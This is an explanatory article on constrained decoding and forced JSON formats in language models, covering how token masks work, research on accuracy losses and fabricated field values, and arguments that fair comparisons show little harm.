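# Do constrained decoding and forced output formats change how language models reason and how honest they are?

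## How models are made to give answers that software can read

Constrained decoding guarantees that a language model's output fits a given format. At each step, software blocks every continuation that would break the format, and the model generates from those that remain. Developers want this guarantee because other programs now read much of what language models write. An accounting system needs the date and total of an invoice in fixed places, and an AI agent that looks up a customer's orders has to write a query that the database can run. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes such structured output as the default interface between models and software.

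The usual format is JSON, a plain-text notation that puts named fields and their values inside curly braces, as in `{"total": 500}`. A schema formally describes the fields an answer must contain and the values each may take. Developers can also use a simpler method, the format request, in which they ask for JSON in the prompt but don't enforce it.

Researchers have found that requiring a format can change the content of a model's answer, though most developers treat format as only a matter of presentation. Models sometimes answer the same questions less accurately when the answers must be formatted. A required field can also lead a model to invent a value when its answer in prose might have been "I don't know." Researchers disagree about how often these effects occur and why, and much of the disagreement is about how constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break the format.

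### One step of constrained decoding

A language model writes in tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a combination of these, such as `{"`. Meta's Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *XGrammar* (2024), a paper on software for constrained decoding. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then either draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling, or takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end.

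Nothing in this loop makes the text follow a format. A model can produce valid JSON for weeks and then add a trailing comma or an introductory sentence, causing the program that reads the answer to fail.

Constrained decoding adds one operation between the probabilities and the draw. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, describe it as a mask: a list with a 1 for each token that may come next and a 0 for each token that may not. The software multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask. What survives usually adds up to less than one, so the software rescales it. Write p(t) for the probability the model gives to token t at this step, and A for the set of tokens that are legal after the text so far. The software then draws from q instead of p:

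q(t) = p(t) / Z if t is in A, and q(t) = 0 if it is not,

where Z is the sum of p(u) over every token u in A.

Z is thus the share of probability that the model had already placed on legal tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) give the formula in this form in *Constrained Decoding* and assume that Z is above zero, since otherwise no token would be left to draw. Z can never exceed one, so dividing by it never makes a legal token less likely. Engines often set the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity instead, as Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) explain in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, which gives the same result.

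A small case shows the arithmetic. One schema in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes an object with a single field, `value`, which must hold a number. Suppose the question is how many legs a spider has, and the answer so far reads `{"value":`. With made-up probabilities, the next step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Legal here? | Probability after masking |
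|---|---|---|---|
| `8` | 0.55 | yes | 0.55 / 0.65 = 0.846 |
| `"` (the start of "eight") | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| `6` | 0.10 | yes | 0.10 / 0.65 = 0.154 |
| `null` (JSON's mark for "no value") | 0.05 | no | 0 |

Z is 0.65. The word "eight" would also have been correct, but the format requires a number rather than a string, so its probability goes to the two digits in proportion to their original probabilities. The 8 is five and a half times as likely as the 6 both before and after the mask. The mask preserves these odds within a single step, but over several tokens it can shift the odds between whole answers, because it takes no account of anything beyond the next token.

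### Turning a schema into a mask

The set of legal tokens changes as the answer grows. OpenAI points out that a curly brace can begin the answer above but is illegal once the text reads `{"val`. The software could test the whole vocabulary against the rules at every step, but the computation needed for each token would then grow with the size of the vocabulary.

Willard and Louf's contribution was to do most of the testing in advance. They turn the format into a finite-state machine, which is a set of numbered states with rules for which character leads from one state to another. Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens, `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, every token except `A` is legal. If the model draws `.2`, the number already has its decimal point, so only `42` and `1` remain legal. If it draws `1`, the same four tokens stay legal.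 The software works out the legal tokens for each state once and stores the list. During generation it only looks up the list, and the time this takes on average no longer depends on the size of the vocabulary.

Finite-state machines cannot keep track of brackets nested to any depth, which JSON allows because objects can contain other objects. OpenAI therefore converts each schema into a context-free grammar, a more powerful kind of rule system that can describe such nesting. This makes the masks harder to prepare. The software has to track which rules are still open, there are too many combinations of open rules to list beforehand, and a single token may close one element and start the next. *XGrammar* is largely a method for preparing these masks quickly.

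This work causes a delay the first time a user sends a new schema. In 2024 OpenAI said the delay was under ten seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, lists a limit of 180 seconds.

A mask also blocks legitimate actions that the grammar doesn't include. Li and colleagues found this in a working agent system built on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The model stopped calling its tools when a schema was switched on for the final answer, and called them again when the schema was switched off and nothing else was changed. They traced this to the mask, which kept the model from writing the tags that open a tool call because the schema didn't allow them.

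### Four ways of imposing a format

A format request is the least strict of the four methods now in common use for getting answers that software can read. The prompt includes an instruction such as "answer in JSON with the fields name and date", and the decoder does not restrict which tokens the model can produce. Capable models usually follow the instruction, but they are not guaranteed to.

JSON mode is stricter. The decoder restricts the output to valid JSON but doesn't control which fields it contains. The prompt must still ask for JSON. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured outputs*, a model in JSON mode that isn't told to write JSON may produce blank space until it hits the length limit. Blank space is legal in JSON, so the mask allows it. OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs call its models, returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the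 conversation.

A strict schema, enforced by the decoder, also fixes the names of the fields, the type of each value and, optionally, a closed list of permitted values. The decoder may not enforce every rule in the schema, however. Anthropic's, for example, does not support minimum and maximum values for numbers. Anthropic's helper software moves these limits into the field's written description, so the model is told the limits but not forced to follow them. The software may then check the answer against them.

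A forced function call restricts the model's reply the most. A function here is an operation that the developer has described to the model by a name and a schema for its arguments, such as `get_weather` with a location. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the model may by default call functions or reply in prose. The "required" setting makes it call at least one function, and the forced setting makes it call exactly one named function, so that the whole reply consists of filled-in arguments. Developers enforce the schema through a separate setting, strict mode, without which OpenAI promises only a best effort at matching it.

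### Where reasoning can go

Models often do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, and the four ways differ in how much they allow this. With a bare format request, the model can reason in prose first and give the JSON at the end, unless the prompt rules this out. In JSON mode and under a strict schema, the visible reply has to be JSON from its first character, so the steps can go in only two places.

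A schema can give the model's reasoning its own field. OpenAI's 2024 announcement illustrates this with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, using a schema with a field for reasoning steps followed by one for the answer. The order matters because each token depends only on the text before it, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. OpenAI's decoder writes fields in the order of the schema. Anthropic's writes all required fields before optional ones, so a developer who places an optional reasoning field above a required answer field will get the answer first, without an error message. Anthropic adds that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

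A model can also reason in extended thinking, which is text it writes before its visible answer. Anthropic describes this text as arriving in separate blocks. A strict schema normally applies only to the answer that follows.

Forced function calls leave the least room for reasoning, although this has been changing. In mid-2025 Anthropic documented that its API forced a call by writing the start of the reply. As a result, Claude produced no reasoning text before the call, even when the prompt asked for it, and combining a forced call with extended thinking returned an error. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists "auto" and "none" as supported settings for tools. OpenAI's reasoning models can return reasoning items with their function calls, and OpenAI instructs developers to pass those items back with the results. An experiment that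 forced calls on a 2024 model with no thinking is therefore weak evidence about a current model that thinks first.

### From Outlines to the commercial APIs

Researchers were already constraining language models' output in 2021, and by early 2023 developers could use libraries such as Microsoft's Guidance. Willard and Louf published their index in July 2023 with an open-source library, Outlines. They timed it against Guidance, which at that point rechecked the text from the beginning and went through all 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary at each step. Guidance slowed down steeply as the output grew longer. The comparison was rough, with one run per length, but the two libraries' designs explain the gap.

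Engines for running open-weight models adopted the technique. vLLM, one of the best known, first used Outlines and then added XGrammar, which cut the time per token by up to a factor of five under load. According to the vLLM post, structured, guided and constrained decoding are all names for the same technique.

Companies that sell access to closed models were later to guarantee the format of answers. OpenAI introduced JSON mode in 2023, and its function calls already accepted a schema. When OpenAI released strict schemas in August 2024, Willison remarked in *OpenAI* that neither earlier feature gave a firm guarantee, while free tools for open-weight models did. OpenAI had trained a new version of GPT-4o to follow complicated schemas. On the company's own test, this model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with the mask added, while an older GPT-4 model scored below 40%.

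Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, according to an early version of its *Structured outputs* documentation. By December 2026 the feature covered all of Anthropic's models. Developers can apply a schema to Claude's final reply, its tool call arguments, or both in the same request.

In its 2026 guides, OpenAI recommends strict schemas over JSON mode wherever the model supports them. It also lets developers supply their own grammar for a tool's input, but warns that a badly designed grammar can make the model drift into long or repetitive text that fits the grammar but has the wrong meaning. Anthropic had been more confident when it launched its version, promising a guaranteed structure "without any impact to model performance".

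### Wrong answers, fabrications and lies

Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of an answer. In one of Willard and Louf's demonstrations, a small version of GPT-2 was prompted for the year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it produced rambling text about 1895 and a place near Paris. Constrained to a year beginning with 19, it produced 1952. Chomsky was born in 1928, so both answers were wrong, but the mask had put the second in a form that a program would accept.

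A wrong answer does not match the facts. A fabrication is a concrete value for which the input gives no evidence, such as a due date for an invoice that doesn't list one, and it can be right by luck. The mask can produce fabrications directly. If the source text for the earlier schema with one numeric field doesn't contain the number, the model might put 0.90 on `null` and spread 0.10 over various digits. Since `null` is illegal, Z is 0.10, and the digits receive all the probability. OpenAI similarly warns developers that, because the model always tries to adhere to the schema, input unrelated to the schema can lead to hallucinated values.

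A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. Showing that a model lied requires both a false value in a field and evidence of what the model believed, such as its reasoning text. The number in the last example doesn't show what the model believed, because the decoder had removed the honest token. The evidence of a lie would be much stronger if `null` had been allowed and the model had noted in its reasoning that the date was missing, then written a plausible date to please the user.

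Abstention means declining to answer for lack of evidence or knowledge, whereas refusal, in the providers' guides, means declining a request for safety reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both let a refusal override the schema and flag it so that software can detect it. Neither describes a similar override for abstention, so a model has to abstain within the schema, through an escape value such as `null`, if the developer has provided one. Developers have a technical reason to leave it out, because Anthropic lists fields that accept either a value or `null` among those that take especially heavy computation to compile, and caps them at 16 per request. It also advises developers with overly complex schemas to make optional fields required.

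Many schemas also ask for a confidence score, which can fail in two independent ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so about nine in ten answers marked 0.9 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its scores to find the errors. A model that gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95 has perfect discrimination, but it is very poorly calibrated if half its answers are wrong.

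### Three explanations of lost accuracy

Lee and colleagues define the format tax as a model's accuracy when it answers in ordinary prose, with no format requested or enforced, minus its accuracy when it gives formatted answers to the same questions. A model that gets 80% right in prose and 74% right in JSON has a format tax of six percentage points.

The cause is hard to isolate because masks rarely come alone. Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt explaining the format whenever a developer sets a schema, and OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message. A test of either product thus measures a request and a mask together. Lee and colleagues did not test a mask without any mention of the format in the prompt, since that combination produced incoherent text. Nguyen and colleagues find three explanations in the literature:

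- The mask does the harm, by blocking tokens the model would otherwise have written and so pushing its reasoning off course.
- The comparison is unfair, because experimenters gave the free-form and the constrained model different prompts or expected different outputs from them, and then blamed the decoder for the gap.
- The request does the harm, because an instruction to answer in a format already lowers accuracy before the decoder has blocked a single token.

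## The case that blocking tokens harms reasoning

Some researchers argue that blocking tokens lowers accuracy by pushing a model toward text it would rarely have produced on its own, which it then completes into a well-formed but wrong answer. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more generally that enforcing a format while a model is still working on a problem often disrupts that work.

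### The study that started the dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on the same questions under increasingly strict format rules. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all small or cheap for their time. Three tasks required reasoning: solving school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of several words (Last Letter), and tracking who holds what after a series of swaps (Shuffled Objects). Four other tasks required choosing a category, such as one of 49 diseases for a patient profile (DDXPlus).

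Tam and colleagues compared four conditions, ordered from loosest to strictest. In the first, the models answered in prose. In the second, two-pass generation, they answered in prose and a second call converted the answer to the required format. In the third, the prompt asked for JSON, XML or YAML, and the fourth used JSON mode. Each format had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Because small changes in wording can change a model's score, they tried nine combinations of task and format descriptions. They also used a separate model to extract the final answer from each response, so that poor formatting would not count as bad reasoning.

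Two-pass generation scored about the same as prose for most models, since both start from the same text. The other conditions differed far more (all figures are percentages of correct answers):

| Task | Model | Free-form | JSON request | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
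| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last Letter | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| DDXPlus | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Gemini's results look like the best evidence that blocking tokens harms reasoning. Asking for JSON didn't lower its GSM8K score and raised its Last Letter score, but JSON mode cut its Last Letter score to almost zero. Broken syntax explains some of the losses elsewhere. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K when asked for JSON, but 60% of its JSON failed to parse, and scores rose when a second call repaired it. Syntax can't explain Llama's 42-point loss on Last Letter, where only 0.15% of its requested JSON failed to parse.

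Forced formats helped on diagnosis, where Gemini's accuracy doubled in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the restriction left fewer ways to pick a wrong answer. That can't fully explain the gain, because JSON mode by itself doesn't limit a field to a list of diseases.

They traced the collapse on Last Letter to the order of the fields. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model committed to an answer before writing any steps. JSON mode leaves the order of fields open, so the mask would have allowed the reasoning to come first. The score of 1.8% therefore mostly measures how badly GPT-3.5 Turbo does this task without reasoning, and is weak evidence that blocking tokens harmed its reasoning.

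A later test in the same paper supports this reading. Tam and colleagues tried OpenAI's newly released strict schemas on GPT-4o mini. On GSM8K, the model scored 94.6% in prose, 87.2% with a format request, 87.0% in JSON mode and 91.7% with a strict schema. On Last Letter, the strict schema scored highest, at 86.1% compared with 83.1% in prose. If accuracy fell steadily as enforcement tightened, the strict schema should have scored lowest on both tasks.

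None of the comparisons with prose isolates the effect of the mask, because the prompt changed too. Comparing a format request with JSON mode comes closer, but the order of the fields also changed. Changing only the wording of the prompt had effects of the same size. With no mask in either case, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 49.3% on GSM8K when Tam and colleagues listed the JSON fields in the prompt and 74.7% when they asked for JSON without listing them. Critics soon objected to the prompts, and their rebuttal became the first argument in defense of constrained decoding.

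### How masking one token at a time distorts whole answers

A better argument against blocking tokens comes from probability theory. Park and colleagues made it in their 2024 work on grammar-aligned decoding, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) restates it.

They start from what a faithful method would do. Let the model write freely, discard every output that breaks the grammar and keep the rest. If P(w) is the probability that the model gives to a complete answer w, the answers that remain follow the distribution

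P(w given that w is valid) = P(w) / (sum of P(v) over all valid answers v).

Dividing the probability of every valid answer by the same number leaves the odds between any two of them unchanged. Masking can change those odds, so it isn't a faster way to get the same result.

Suppose an answer has an opening and an ending. The model opens with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. It then writes a valid ending 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

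| Opening | Model's probability | Valid endings | Valid answers per 100 free attempts | Share after discarding invalid answers | Share with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 6 | 6/42 = 14% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 90% | 36 | 36/42 = 86% | 40% |

The mask allows both openings because each can lead to a valid ending, however unlikely the model is to write it. Once the software has drawn A, the mask blocks nine tenths of what the model would have written next and forces the answer into the remaining tenth. As a result, A begins three in five answers, although it would begin only one in seven of the valid answers the model writes without the mask.

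The general formula follows from the single step described earlier, in which the software divides each legal token's probability by Z, the share of probability on legal tokens. Over a whole answer of n tokens the divisions multiply:

masked probability of w = P(w) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

Answers beginning with A have a total P of 0.06 and a Z of 0.1, so their probability under the mask is 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. Answers beginning with B have a total P of 0.36 and a Z of 0.9, so theirs is 0.36/0.9 = 0.4. The mask therefore inflates an answer's probability most when the model had put the least probability on staying within the grammar along the way.

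The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by c and then rescales. Here c is the chance that the model would finish with something valid if it wrote freely from that token on. Park and colleagues call c expected future grammaticality. In the example, the products are 0.6 × 0.1 and 0.4 × 0.9, which rescale to 14% and 86% again. An ordinary mask in effect sets every nonzero c to one.

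Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, describe a toy test that Park and colleagues devised to expose the error. The prompt asks for five random bits, and the grammar accepts only 00000 or a string that starts with 1. That allows 17 strings, so 00000 should turn up about once in 17 answers. With a mask it turns up about half the time, because the model picks 0 as the first bit about half the time and the mask then forces the other four bits to be 0. Drawing more samples doesn't correct this bias.

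In their example, a programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants the rank of a matrix. The model assigns 57.4% probability to `matrix_rank`, a name that this version no longer has, 19.2% to its correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, a real function that computes something else. The mask allows the token `matrix` because other function names begin with it, so the model usually writes it. After `matrix_`, the model assigns 99.6% probability to `rank`, but the mask blocks it. As a result, the model answers `matrix_power` 57.7% of the time, nearly three times as often as the correct name.

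The distortion is limited, however, because for a given prompt a mask changes an answer only if the model would otherwise have produced an illegal token somewhere in it. A model that breaks the grammar in 2% of its free outputs can therefore lose at most two percentage points of accuracy to the mask. The argument against masking applies mainly to models that often break the format. It also assumes that the model's own probabilities are worth preserving. As *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* explains, practical methods stay close to the model's distribution because they cannot measure an answer's usefulness while generating it. Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that the mask does no harm when the prompt and the expected output are the same with and without it.

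### How much the distortion costs in practice

Yongmin Li and colleagues measured the distortion by completing the same code with three decoders: one without a mask, one with an ordinary mask, and AdapTrack, which backs up and tries another route when the model's most likely continuations are illegal. All three decoders get the same context, so the comparison isolates the effect of the mask.

A synthetic test of AdapTrack used 419 functions from the first version of the TensorFlow library that exist in the second version only under a longer name. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B had to name each function in code that gave no hint of the version. When the second version was the right one, the model wrote the correct name 7.2% of the time without a mask, 18.4% with one and 54.9% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the figures were 21.7%, 35.6% and 49.3%. The mask more than doubled accuracy in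 the synthetic test, but the gain with AdapTrack was more than four times as large.

The effects were smaller on ordinary programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of short exercises, the same model solved 65.4% of the exercises without a mask, 64.2% with one and 69.2% with AdapTrack. Other models gained or lost a few points with the mask, and occasionally many more. Where the mask lowered scores, Yongmin Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the checker it relied on, which rejected some programs that would have passed the tests.

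Correcting the distortion takes extra computing time. The simplest method is to generate text without the mask and discard invalid outputs, but when Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for test scripts for a database engine, only 2 of 500 attempts fitted the grammar. Park and colleagues' method records each invalid output and removes its probability from later draws. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this is slow when there are many ways to fail, because the method must produce each error before it can avoid it. On the database scripts, 100 draws with this method were further from the faithful distribution than plain masking was. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead take a masked answer, cut it off partway and regenerate the rest under the mask. They then accept or reject the new version based on the probability the model assigns to it, and repeated rounds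 bring the results steadily closer to the faithful distribution.

### Small models and the wrong meeting

Small models follow formats less reliably than large ones, so a mask has more to block. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, two from Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and SmolLM2 (1.7 billion). Each model answered 1,000 artificial problems in five ways. The problems involved two-step arithmetic, joining letters, tracking objects, simple logic and tool calls. Ray defines the constraint tax as the accuracy a model loses when software enforces a schema instead of leaving the format to the prompt, and counts any gain as zero.

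Enforcing a schema with a single answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and a program reading the answers can't detect these errors.

The loss looks smaller when only answers that such a program could use are counted. Many of the correct answers under the format request were in broken JSON, which software couldn't use. Ray therefore also reports executable accuracy, the share of outputs that were both correct and usable by a program, and it fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. On arithmetic it rose from 3.3% to 5.3%, although the share of correct answers of any kind fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. The schema raised SmolLM2's overall accuracy but lowered that of both Qwen models. It also lowered the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, from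 39.0% to 23.7%.

Ray's most striking result comes from a calendar task in which Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into objects with a date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. All 200 objects were valid both with a format request and with the schema enforced, but accuracy fell from 91.5% with the request to 48.0% with enforcement. Of the 104 wrong objects under enforcement, 102 had only the wrong duration. In one of these, a 30-minute meeting with Leo became 180 minutes.

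This loss of 43.5 points is far larger than a mask alone could cause. If the model's unenforced answers met the schema 200 times out of 200, a mask that blocked only schema violations would have had almost nothing to block, so something else must have changed. Constrained decoders often fix details that a schema leaves open, such as the order of the fields, and a validity check may accept extra text around the object that a mask would block. The prompt may also have differed, since Ray's printed template doesn't name the fields and a model of this size is unlikely to have guessed them all correctly 200 times. A software bug is also possible, especially since the errors were concentrated in one field. Ray doesn't trace the cause. The result shows that turning on enforcement can make an application perform much worse while its validity score stays perfect, but it doesn't show that blocking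 invalid tokens damaged the model's reasoning.

The same ceiling applies to the object-tracking problems, where 98.7% of outputs were already valid and accuracy still fell by 12.5 points. Ray repeated the schema test on a second serving engine. The results for the two smaller Qwen models replicated, but SmolLM2's accuracy changed with the engine, which is another sign that the implementation affects the results.

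In a smaller trial with four models, Ray tested schemas with and without a field for a rationale. Accuracy was 26.8% with only an answer field and 36.5% with a rationale field added. Letting the model reason first and formatting the answer afterwards gave 40.7%. Part of the harm from a strict schema may therefore come from leaving no space for the model to write out its reasoning.

Other tests of small models found milder effects. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding made every output valid and fixed values of the wrong type, but content errors remained in harder tasks such as multi-step function calls. *STAGE* (2026), a study of turning source texts into JSON, tested Qwen3 4B with and without a mask, with extended thinking switched off. The mask raised the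 share of outputs that met the schema from 92.1% to 95.2% but lowered the share that matched the reference exactly from 38.4% to 34.3%. About 8% of the unmasked outputs broke the schema, which is more than enough for the mask to have caused the four-point loss.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has only been trained to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to answer requests. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared the two kinds across 11 open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They report that constrained decoding often helps base models but frequently makes instruction-tuned models worse at open-ended tasks. From the probabilities the models assigned, they conclude that the mask forces a model out of natural prose and into structured wording that it rates as less likely.

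All six instruction-tuned models in their tests did worse with a mask on two tasks. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, Mistral 7B fell from 81.1% to 73.7% and Llama 3 8B from 75.1% to 72.7%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as avoiding a certain punctuation mark, Llama fell from 84.1% to 52.6%. Some of the IFEval loss may be an artifact, since wrapping a reply in JSON can itself break an instruction about punctuation or layout.

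The benefit to base models is less clear in the figures. On SQuAD, two of the five base models improved with a mask, Llama from 42.5% to 59.6% and Mistral from 64.7% to 71.5%, while the other three lost between 17 and 34 points. On IFEval, two also improved and three got worse. On a test of factual accuracy in short biographies, five of the six instruction-tuned models scored higher with a mask, though most of them stated far fewer facts. Instruction tuning is therefore a poor predictor of whether a mask will hurt a model.

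These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the mask. Schall and de Melo chose the best prompt separately for each combination of model, task and decoding method. That gives each method a fair chance, but the two scores being compared can come from different prompts. On the multiple-choice tests, where most differences were small, they used no mask. They wrote the opening of a JSON object into the text and compared the probabilities of the possible answers.

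### Changing only the decoder

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the cleanest recent evidence for this view. It compares free-form answers with requested JSON, then requested JSON with JSON enforced by a grammar, keeping the task, schema and random seeds the same. Across three models, the effect of requesting JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b (on noisier data), and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

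If Llama's prompt was identical in both conditions, at least a quarter of its requested-JSON answers must have contained something the grammar forbids, perhaps reasoning written before the JSON object. In that case, a mask would have removed the reasoning. The other two models lost so little that Llama's figure can't represent language models in general, and other researchers divide the loss differently between requesting the format and enforcing it. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), for instance, cites average losses of 3.9 points from the request and 1.6 more from enforcement.

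Constrained decoding can sharply reduce even a large model's accuracy. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tested models on producing data objects such as orders and invoices. Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, got 92.5% right at the first attempt when it wrote plain JSON and 35.0% under constrained decoding, though it reached 100% after rounds of repair. By contrast, a weaker model rose from 0% to 75%. The paper attributes Hermes's drop to interference with its natural probabilities. As with the calendar result, this is hard to square with the model's accuracy in plain JSON, because a mask should have little to block when the model already writes correct JSON nine times out of ten. A mismatch between what the checker accepts and what the decoder allows is at least as likely.

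### Agents that answered without looking anything up

The mask can also prevent a model from taking an action, a harm that accuracy benchmarks don't measure. Li and colleagues saw a schema stop tool calls in an agent system that helps exporters assess inquiries from foreign buyers. In the standard test, a lighting importer asks for a quote on 2,000 reels of LED strip lights, and the model has instructions to search the web for the buyer's background and consult a knowledge base on product standards.

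Li and colleagues ran seven models under three settings: tools without a schema, tools with a schema, and a schema without tools. Only the API settings changed, while the prompts, the tool definitions and the code that read the output stayed the same. With tools alone, every model called them in all five runs. With a schema added, the six open-weight models never called a tool, but GPT-5.4 mini, the one closed model, still called them in every run. Five runs of one inquiry per setting is a small sample, but more than 200 further queries to one of the Qwen models also produced no calls.

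None of the model-level changes tested restored the tool calls. A schema with one to three fields had the same effect as one with more than twenty. Neither instructions to use the tools nor the API setting that requires a tool call made a difference. Fine-tuning on as many as 6,000 examples also failed.

Li and colleagues found the cause by tracing the schema through the source code of SGLang, a serving engine, to the point where it applies the mask. Qwen models open a tool call with a tag that begins with `<`. Li and colleagues checked the start of the answer, of a field name and of a value, and the mask blocked `<` at all three. They conclude that JSON never allows `<`, which is too strong, because a quoted string can contain it. However, a tag inside a string would only be part of a field's text, so their conclusion about tool calls still holds. Fine-tuning didn't help because it changes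 the model's scores, which the mask then overrides.

This is the clearest case of harm from the mask itself, because Li and colleagues left the prompts unchanged and identified the blocked token. They traced the problem only for Qwen's call format in one engine, but the same mechanism probably explains the results for the other open-weight models. A schema and tools can work together, as they did for GPT-5.4 mini, perhaps because OpenAI's decoder allows tool calls.

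Without their tools, the models still filled in the form. GPT-OSS-20B tended to return empty lists. Qwen3.5 122B filled the field for the buyer's background with what it labeled simulated web search results. Some outputs set the `need_search` field to true, with no search before or after. The mask prevented the models from searching, but it did not force them to invent findings. The background field accepted any text, including a statement that no search had taken place.

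Li and colleagues also hypothesize that a model facing several demands at once prioritizes satisfying the schema over deciding what to do, which they call constraint priority inversion. They did not test this. The outputs with `need_search` set to true are consistent with it, but equally consistent with a model that identified the need for a search and couldn't start one because the grammar blocked the tool call. A grammar that permitted both JSON and tool-call tags would distinguish the two explanations. If the models then called their tools, the mask would be enough to explain the earlier failures. If they still didn't, the hypothesis would have its first real support.

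Li and colleagues fix this by separating tool use from formatting. In the first pass, the model has no schema and can search as often as it needs. The software then adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again, with the schema on and the tools off. In the production system, this raised the share of sessions with a tool call from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls in each, and every final answer still met the schema. The method requires an extra model call and a longer prompt. Li and colleagues counted a session as a success if it called a tool and returned valid JSON, so their figures don't measure how often the resulting analysis of the buyer was correct.

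## The case that constrained decoding is harmless when compared fairly

Defenders of constrained decoding argue that the accuracy gaps in experiments like the one by Tam and colleagues come from unequal prompts, not from the mask. If the prompt, the expected output and the scoring rule are the same with and without the mask, they expect the mask not to lower accuracy, and often to raise it.

### The rebuttal from .txt

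*Say What You Mean* (2024), by Will Kurt of .txt, is an early statement of this view. The company makes constrained-decoding software, including the Outlines library, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Kurt examined the data published by Tam and colleagues, focusing on the Last Letter task, where Llama 3 8B had scored 70.1% in prose and 7.6% in JSON mode. In the JSON-mode prompt, the model was instructed to use "the tool", but the prompt didn't describe any tool, mention JSON, or list the fields. Kurt argues that a well-informed person couldn't have worked out from this prompt what to write.

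Kurt also objects to using a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answers. Kurt extracted the answers from one file of Llama's recorded prose responses in three ways. A strict search pattern, which accepted only the wording the prompt had requested, scored 35%. Claude's extraction scored 57%, and a looser set of handwritten patterns scored 61%. The difference came from responses such as "e-S-S-E", which a program expecting four letters would reject. More than a third of the prose score in this file therefore depended on a second model cleaning up the answers, which a mask makes unnecessary. The objection matters more to a developer, who would have to pay for the second model, than to someone asking whether the first model reasoned worse.

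Kurt then reran Last Letter on the same Llama model, using the same prompt with and without a mask. Kurt replaced the original worked example because it had two names, while every question had four.

| Prompt asks for | Mask | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose ending in a set phrase | No | 66% |
| Prose ending in a set phrase | Yes | 68% |
| JSON | No | 73% |
| JSON | Yes | 77% |

Kurt got similar results on the other two reasoning tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K was 77% without a mask and 78% with one, and accuracy on Shuffled Objects was 41% without a mask and 44% with one.

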